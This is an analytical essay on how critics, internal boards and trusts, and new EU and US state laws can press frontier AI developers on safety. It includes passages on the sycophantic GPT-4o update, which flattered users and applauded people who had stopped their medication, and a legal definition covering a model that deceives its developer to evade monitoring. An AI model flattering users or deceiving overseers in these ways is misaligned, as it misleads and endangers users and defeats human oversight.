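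The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies as a whole in its *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

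The Future of Life Institute had graded eight of these companies in December 2025. By July, one had improved, four had got worse and three had stayed the same. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported in December that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were among the worst performers, each with a D. Meta then rose to D+ and the other two fell to F, so bad publicity alone doesn't explain why Meta improved. Among other things, Meta published a more detailed safety framework. The institute notes that several companies did this as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so Meta may have been responding to the law more than to its grade.

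In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and none of the other five companies did better than a D+, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to a C. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. An overall grade can hide such a retreat, because a company can offset a broken promise by publishing more test results.

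The grades also depend on the judges, who each decide how much weight to give the indicators. They include professors of computer science and campaigners such as Sneha Revanur, who leads the youth organisation Encode. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven judges agreed on a C or gave widely different grades that averaged to one. A change of a third of a grade, such as Meta's, may therefore mean very little.

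### Three campaigns

Campaigns usually ask one developer to do one thing, so it is easier to see whether they succeeded. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the developers responded very differently.

| Case | What critics wanted | What the developer did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A safety report at release | Published a short model card, then a fuller one | About three weeks, then about three months |
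| GPT-4o, 2025 | An end to the flattery | Withdrew the update and promised stricter checks | Three days, then a week |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, 2026 | An unconditional promise to pause | Clarified some points and gave its trustees new powers, but did not restore the promise | Five weeks, then nine weeks |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Critics objected that Google had promised governments it would report on the safety of its important models. Google replied that this was an experimental release and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It then published one on 16 April, about two months before general availability, which suggests that the criticism led it to publish sooner. Policy experts complained that the first card contained too little information to be useful, and Google published more information in June.

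In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outsiders who had tested each model. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release in November 2025, but by then European rules on documentation had taken effect and California had passed its own law. The letter may have helped, but these legal changes are also a plausible reason.

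In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no leading developer announced such a pause. The letter brought the subject to many more people's attention, but it called for every developer to make a large sacrifice at once and had no way to make any of them go first.

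OpenAI responded fastest of the three developers. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That weekend, users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Altman acknowledged the problem on 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

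A week after the release, OpenAI explained that some of its testers had felt beforehand that something was slightly off. It had gone ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. Users' complaints had led it to restore the old version and change its release rules, which the testers' doubts had not done. It helped that anyone could reproduce the fault in a minute and that the old version was easy to restore.

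Most of these critics were customers, though, and customers don't always want more caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded the old model back, often because they had grown attached to its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Critics of Anthropic's rewritten policy asked for something more demanding. GovAI explains that in earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay in only two cases. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic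 risk and it cannot yet match them. Unless it is clearly ahead, Anthropic has no obligation to delay if even one of those competitors presses ahead without strong protections.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

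Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the policy change in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that Anthropic's staff had said they might revise the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on what other companies did.

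In its first revision, on 2 April, Anthropic made two clarifications that it credited to readers. One concerned the threshold for AI research, and the other stated that Anthropic was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The critics had wanted an obligation to pause, and nobody had seriously doubted that Anthropic was free to do so.

A second, more substantive revision on 29 April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say whether outside critics had asked for this.

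In July Anthropic changed the research threshold again because of "further issues that have come up in discussion". Under the new version, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI is making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This may be a better definition of runaway progress, but it is also harder to meet, so critics who ask for clearer rules can end up with weaker ones. In the same revision, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance.

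The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic that month to restore its promise to pause. The July version was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

Anthropic has since delayed a model without restoring the promise. Its chief executive announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wants time to develop new protections and could extend the delay in January. According to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the delay covers the general release of new advanced models. The old promise had also covered their development.

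Nolan points out that the announcement came while Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. That makes it plausible that criticism contributed. But Anthropic had determined three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for accelerating research. Amodei also used the same essay to propose principles for legislation, so he may have wanted to show lawmakers that a delay was possible. Outsiders can't say how much each reason mattered without knowing more about how the company reached the decision.

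The rules could still change. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy includes a duty to slow down regardless of what competitors do, the critics will have got much of what they asked for, almost a year later.

In these three cases, developers acted more quickly when the request was easier to meet. OpenAI could restore an earlier version and Google only had to publish a document, but Anthropic would have had to risk falling behind its competitors. Three cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI may also have moved quickly because GPT-4o was causing visible problems for its users. Still, a critic who wants a difficult change probably needs either a lot of patience or help from someone with authority over the company.

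### The risk of punishing openness

Some people object that publicity penalizes the developers who disclose the most. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six reviewers spent months critiquing it. A company that publishes no safety case avoids that scrutiny. Anthropic made a clear promise and later admitted publicly that it was changing it, after which *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dialled back its safety commitments. A competitor that had never promised anything would not have faced that coverage. If developers conclude that silence is safer, criticism could leave the public knowing less.

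The Transparency Index offers some support for this. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits is somewhat different from fear of bad publicity, but it would have the same effect. When companies explain their secrecy, they mostly mention competitors and security. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 items, and Google argued that details of its computing power could help competitors or attackers. These may be the real reasons, but a company that was afraid of criticism would be unlikely to say so.

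The objection is much weaker against scorecards than against news stories or detailed reviews. In the Transparency Index, a company that discloses nothing on an item gets no point for it. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first partly because it publishes so much, and gave failing grades to companies that publish very little. Developers that refuse to take part also gain little, because researchers can still score them from public information.

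Critics who write about a single company can also point out what its competitors have left out. Suppose one developer publishes 40 safety tests and experts find serious flaws in five, while another publishes none. The second developer looks better if critics count flaws, but the first looks better if they count the tests that survived outside scrutiny, with 35 against none. Counting the surviving tests is fairer, because there is no reason to think the unpublished tests are better than the published ones.

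However, the strength of this reply depends on the audience. An investor or a business customer might look up both companies, but most people who see a critical headline won't check what a competitor disclosed. Critics can distinguish a company that admits a fault from one that gets caught, but they can't make journalists do the same. A legal duty to disclose would address the problem more directly, because companies couldn't avoid criticism by publishing nothing. The most open developers would lose the least from such a duty, since they already publish much of what it would require.

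## Boards, trusts and advisers inside the company

A critic who wins over a developer's customers or staff still has to wait for its executives to change their minds. If the company has a body that can give the executives orders, persuading that body may be quicker.

Such a body can have great formal power and still fail to enforce its decisions. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board could not keep the company going without them, and most of the directors who had removed him then left.

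| Body | Legal basis | What it can order | Who can override it | Has it acted on outside criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A special share, plus Anthropic's own safety policy | Replace most directors; require an outside review | Founders and employees together; the board can also rewrite the policy | It had not requested a review by August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Delay or halt a release | The Foundation's board, which chooses its members | Unknown, because its proceedings are confidential |
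| OpenAI's expert council on well-being | OpenAI's invitation | Nothing | OpenAI's executives | It objected to a product that OpenAI later shelved, for reasons that remain unclear |

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The trust exists to hold them to this duty. The company's charter created a special share, Class T, for the trust alone. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the holder of that share can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven directors.

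The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is only one seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a safety decision. The trust can prevent this by filling its seats, but all four of its directors would still have to vote together, and they have no obligation to vote as the trustees wish.

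The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it makes outside experts more important to the trustees. A former central banker can probably recognise a badly supported argument, but may need help to judge whether Anthropic has measured the speed of its research correctly.

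Sources describe the trust's power over individual decisions differently. Bilanz writes that the trust can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the prospectus the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trust has no general veto but can veto risk reports that rely heavily on the risk other developers already create. This veto is less secure than the trust's right to choose directors because it comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust but without its consent. If the trustees objected, they would have to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about one report.

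### Who can overrule the trust

Until the share sale, outsiders could not read the rules for overruling the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Loops found no provision in the charter letting shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Under the new arrangement described in the prospectus, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once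 the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders cannot stop the founders in an ordinary vote, however many shares they buy, so a critic gains little by persuading them to vote for more caution.

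The employees' role could help or hurt a critic. If the founders wanted to overrule the trust after it had acted on a serious safety objection, they would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, that the objection was wrong. But employees usually own ordinary shares too, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. The need for an employee vote makes it harder for the founders to overrule the trust quietly, but they might still win the vote without much difficulty.

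### The power to ask for a review

Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised it regular briefings that month. The company still proposes the reviewers, who must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work must not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on continued work with AI companies, which could exclude some small evaluators.

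The trust's approval partly solves the problem of a developer choosing its own critic, because the trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly. The policy doesn't let them propose a tougher one, but they could keep refusing until Anthropic did. Anthropic must then carry out the review. However, the trust may ask for a review of only part of a report, and the review may be private.

The trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August risk report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the trust should use it next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, but published its reviews only in October and November. A request from the trust would have set a 30-day target for comments on the whole report.

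The rule requires an external review of Anthropic's next report, due by mid-February 2027, only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research and the public version leaves out too much. The trust can decide by itself whether too much has been left out. Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold but named no model, so it could argue that no model in the next report qualifies. That would be hard to defend, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold separately include external review, and the trust could settle the question by requesting one.

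### Two hundred readers

At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the unredacted risk report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. According to the policy, this is so that employees who have read the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important. A company could fairly easily mislead the public with a selective summary if only ten people had seen the original, but executives know that some of 200 readers are likely to notice.

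Anthropic employees can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, and Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them. In March 2026 it published changes that also let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

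These channels are designed for reporting broken rules. A risk report can follow every procedure and still be wrong, so an employee who reads METR's criticism and thinks Anthropic's conclusion is weak may have no breach to report. Employees can comment on a draft when Anthropic asks for internal feedback, and the board and trust receive that feedback. But an employee who first learns of a problem from an outside review, after the report is final, has no equally clear way to raise it. There is no public case of one of the 200 readers forcing a correction, but this is weak evidence either way because Anthropic would probably handle such a correction internally.

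### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, then reorganised it that September without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI authorised the committee to help oversee major releases and to delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the Foundation and confirmed that it could halt a release.

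A critic would achieve more by persuading this committee than by persuading Anthropic's trust, at least when time is short. The committee can hold back a single model while it asks for better evidence. The trust would normally have to work through its directors, and removing a director over one release would seem disproportionate.

The committee's weakness is that it depends on the Foundation's board, and everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. Directors who had just approved a plan for selling a model might be reluctant to back a committee that wanted to delay it. The agreements could also change. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify them if its structure got in the way of a share sale.

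Kolter told AP in late 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. It may have helped slow Astra in August 2026, but outsiders can't know without some account of what it did. Because of this secrecy, critics don't know which arguments have persuaded the committee before, so they can't tell whether it is worth approaching. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed, and the general reason for each, without revealing much about the models.

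### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, decisions about models near a threshold go to internal councils. These councils can restrain a product team, but their members work for Google, and outside critics have no right to present their case to them. Google set up an external advisory council on AI in 2019 but dissolved it after about a week, after employees protested over one of its members.

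Meta's Oversight Board is more independent but has a different purpose. Funded by a separate trust, it decides whether Meta should have removed particular posts from Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has committed to follow those decisions. Its wider policy recommendations are only advice. The board does not decide whether an AI model is safe to release; under Meta's 2025 framework, senior executives do.

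xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. An outside critic of xAI would therefore have to persuade its management, which means largely persuading Musk.

OpenAI's committee can hold back a model, but none of these arrangements gives people outside management that power. Founders also dominate shareholder votes at Google's parent company and Meta, so a challenge by other investors would probably fail.

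### Advisers on the adult-content mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people. The council would advise the company on healthy uses of ChatGPT, while OpenAI remained responsible for its decisions. On the same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

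*The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. The second fear had some basis in OpenAI's own data, since its age-estimation system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults.

OpenAI did not cancel the feature after the January meeting. It had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed the launch again, saying it had more important work to do. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, after staff and investors also raised concerns. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of such conversations first.

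The council may well have contributed, particularly because its objections reached the press, and OpenAI's wish for more research matches the council's worry about dependence. But the company was also dropping other side projects at the time, its age checks were not good enough, and investors had much more power over it than the eight advisers did. There isn't enough evidence to say that OpenAI would have launched the feature without the council's objections.

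Unlike most outside critics, advisers like these learn about a product from the company before it launches. They can also resign, and a joint resignation would be embarrassing. But OpenAI was free to carry on despite its advisers' unanimous objection, and it did so for about two months. If the Safety and Security Committee had ordered a delay over the same objection, the company would have had to wait.

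### A conclusion that fails review

Suppose Anthropic's next risk report concludes that the risk from automated research is low, and the trust has asked for a public review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report on 1 February and send it to the board and the trust that day. The reviewer must receive it by 8 February and has until 10 March to comment. She finds that the company's evidence would look much the same if the risk were moderate, so it doesn't support the report's conclusion.

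By then, more than five weeks have passed since the executives made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and trust consider a report, but it doesn't yet require this. The reviewer publishes her disagreement and her reasons, leaving out confidential details. The executives, directors and trustees can all read what she publishes, but none of them has to respond.

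It would be worse if she were an informal adviser who had raised the problem in January. The executives would have received her comments before approving the report, but the policy only requires them to pass on internal feedback to the board and the trust. Her objection might go no further than the two executives whose judgement she was questioning.

After a public review, those two executives can revise the report, add safeguards or do nothing. If they do nothing, the board can order them to act. If the board won't, the trust can ask for a second review or replace directors. The founders may then try to win over the employees and overrule the trust. At each step, the people in charge can decide that the reviewer is mistaken, or that she is right but the matter is too minor to justify the conflict.

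The reviewer's position would be much stronger if Anthropic had argued that its models added little to the danger other developers were already creating. The executives could not then go ahead unless both the trust and the board approved the report, and the trustees could refuse to decide until they had read her review.

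## Laws that give outside findings force

If a reviewer fails to persuade a developer's executives, board and trustees, a public authority may still be able to act on the objection. Depending on the law, the authority can make the developer publish its safety rules and test results, admit an auditor, answer questions, or change or withdraw a model.

Legislators can grant any of these powers without the others. A duty to publish informs critics, but a company that complies can keep selling a model they consider dangerous. An auditor may find a serious fault but have no way to get it fixed. The European Union and three American states have written laws specifically for the most advanced models, but only the EU's law lets an authority reverse a safety decision.

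| Power over the developer | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it publish | Partly, since most documents go only to officials | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027, and its framework from 2028 |
| Make it admit an auditor | Yes, experts whom the Commission appoints | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Make it answer | Yes, to the Commission | Only by justifying changes to its framework | As in California | As in California |
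| Make it change or withdraw a model | **Yes** | No | No | No |

None of these laws requires developers to reply to outside critics. A developer can ignore a scholar's letter unless an authority raises the same point.

### From expert to order in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

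Outside experts have a formal role through a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent specialists. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to count as a systemic-risk model. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so members could attach a critic's analysis.

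At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, must agree to an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the detailed rules. The preamble in Springlex (2025) justifies this threshold by the possible consequences for the developer. The rule prevents a few experts with a grudge from starting an investigation. But a critic who convinces the three members who know most about biological weapons would still need 28 more votes, many of them from members who may work in other fields.

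After an alert, the AI Office informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may then investigate. Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to investigate or to tell the panel why it decided not to. The Commission can also investigate without an alert.

The Commission would probably begin by asking the developer for information. Article 91 lets it request the documents a developer must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. A developer that refuses, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine. This is the strongest duty to answer in any of the four laws, but the answers go to officials, and the public may never see them.

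After consulting the Board, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the evaluation. The experts can get access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, and Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* quotes the wording that extends this access to source code. A developer can face a fine if it refuses access to the Commission's experts, although it can turn away METR or Apollo Research.

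The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures the Commission can then request. The developer may have to meet basic duties, such as keeping proper documentation. It may have to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Or it may have to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. According to the text in RGPD's *Power to request measures*, the developer can use this dialogue to offer commitments. The Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The developer could not then drop its commitments as freely as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

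The Act describes all these measures as requests, but a developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A critic outside the panel has no formal role in this process. Article 89 lets businesses that build their own products on a model complain to the AI Office, but it gives scholars and campaign groups no such right. They can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A scholar would do better to write to the AI Office directly, or to find a business customer who shares the concern and will complain.

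### When the European powers began

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not evaluate their models or fine them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of these models, so the Commission could not yet have acted on the six reviewers' criticism of its safety case.

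An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before these powers began. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's consolidated text of the amended Act still contains its powers to evaluate these models and have them withdrawn.

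It is unclear whether the scientific panel has issued an alert, since Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish one. There is a fair argument for confidentiality while a suspicion remains unproven, but it keeps critics from learning what kind of evidence persuades the panel. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and an investigation it opened on the first day might still be unfinished, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use those powers.

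### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to test systemic-risk models but doesn't specify how much of the testing outsiders should do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and developers that follow the code can use it to show they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

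Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable because so few qualified evaluators are available, but a developer might also get no applicants because it offered unattractive terms.

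Once the model is on the market, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning, evaluators must be able to read it. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not endangering the public. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

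These terms give evaluators more protection than several of OpenAI's pilot agreements. However, the rules on access and publication cover models on the market, so they wouldn't help Transluce publish what it learns about models that only OpenAI uses.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators who tested it. An evaluator's criticism can therefore reach a regulator even if the developer rejects it. This may be the Code's most useful provision for critics, because the AI Office has the power to ask the questions that the evaluator could not get answered. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but a developer that did so would have to show another way that it was complying with the Act.

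### What the three states require

The first of the three American laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat much of its wording.

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a 100-person threshold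 for New York, but the final text of New York's law uses the same 50-person threshold as the other two states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
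| Who can sue for breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | **Every year from 2028** |

Each state requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and uses third parties to assess risks. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can.

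The duty to comply makes a company's own promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that broke its framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's attorney general can now seek a penalty. But the company still writes the framework, so the law gives it a new reason to use the vague wording that Stelling and her colleagues criticised. New York's law may partly address this, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

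A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. Critics can dispute the justification, but the change stands even if the justification is poor.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that has received a clear explanation of its mistake will find it harder to argue that repeating the claim was reasonable. A critic can therefore increase a developer's legal risk by sending a good objection to the right person and keeping a copy, though nobody can be sure how much weight a court would give the objection.

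Large developers must also submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, by default every three months, although a company can propose a different schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries, so officials would have to notice weak arguments themselves or hire outside critics to help.

### Whom critics and employees can tell

Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to an official body in each state. The body must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A badly designed test is not an incident, so most of the expert criticism that developers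 receive cannot be reported this way.

Employees who assess or manage these risks have better protection in California and Illinois. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with it. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. An employee who raises the hypothetical biologist's objection as evidence of a serious danger would have a right to these updates, but the biologist would not.

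Under California's SB 53, if employees sue over retaliation and show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR about a flaw can't rely on them, even if telling the attorney general the same thing would be protected. Developers that invite assessors in could close this gap by contract. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

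### The powers that legislators removed

Earlier versions of these laws would have gone further. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), reports that SB 53 adopted key elements of the group's findings.

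The final version of SB 53 does not require audits, although the experts had recommended third-party assessments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

The New York legislature's original bill also banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the attorney general could also have read a developer's unredacted safety plan. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 without the ban and with penalties about a tenth as large.

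A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. It would matter even less to OpenAI or Anthropic, but a court finding that either had misled the public could damage that company much more than the penalty.

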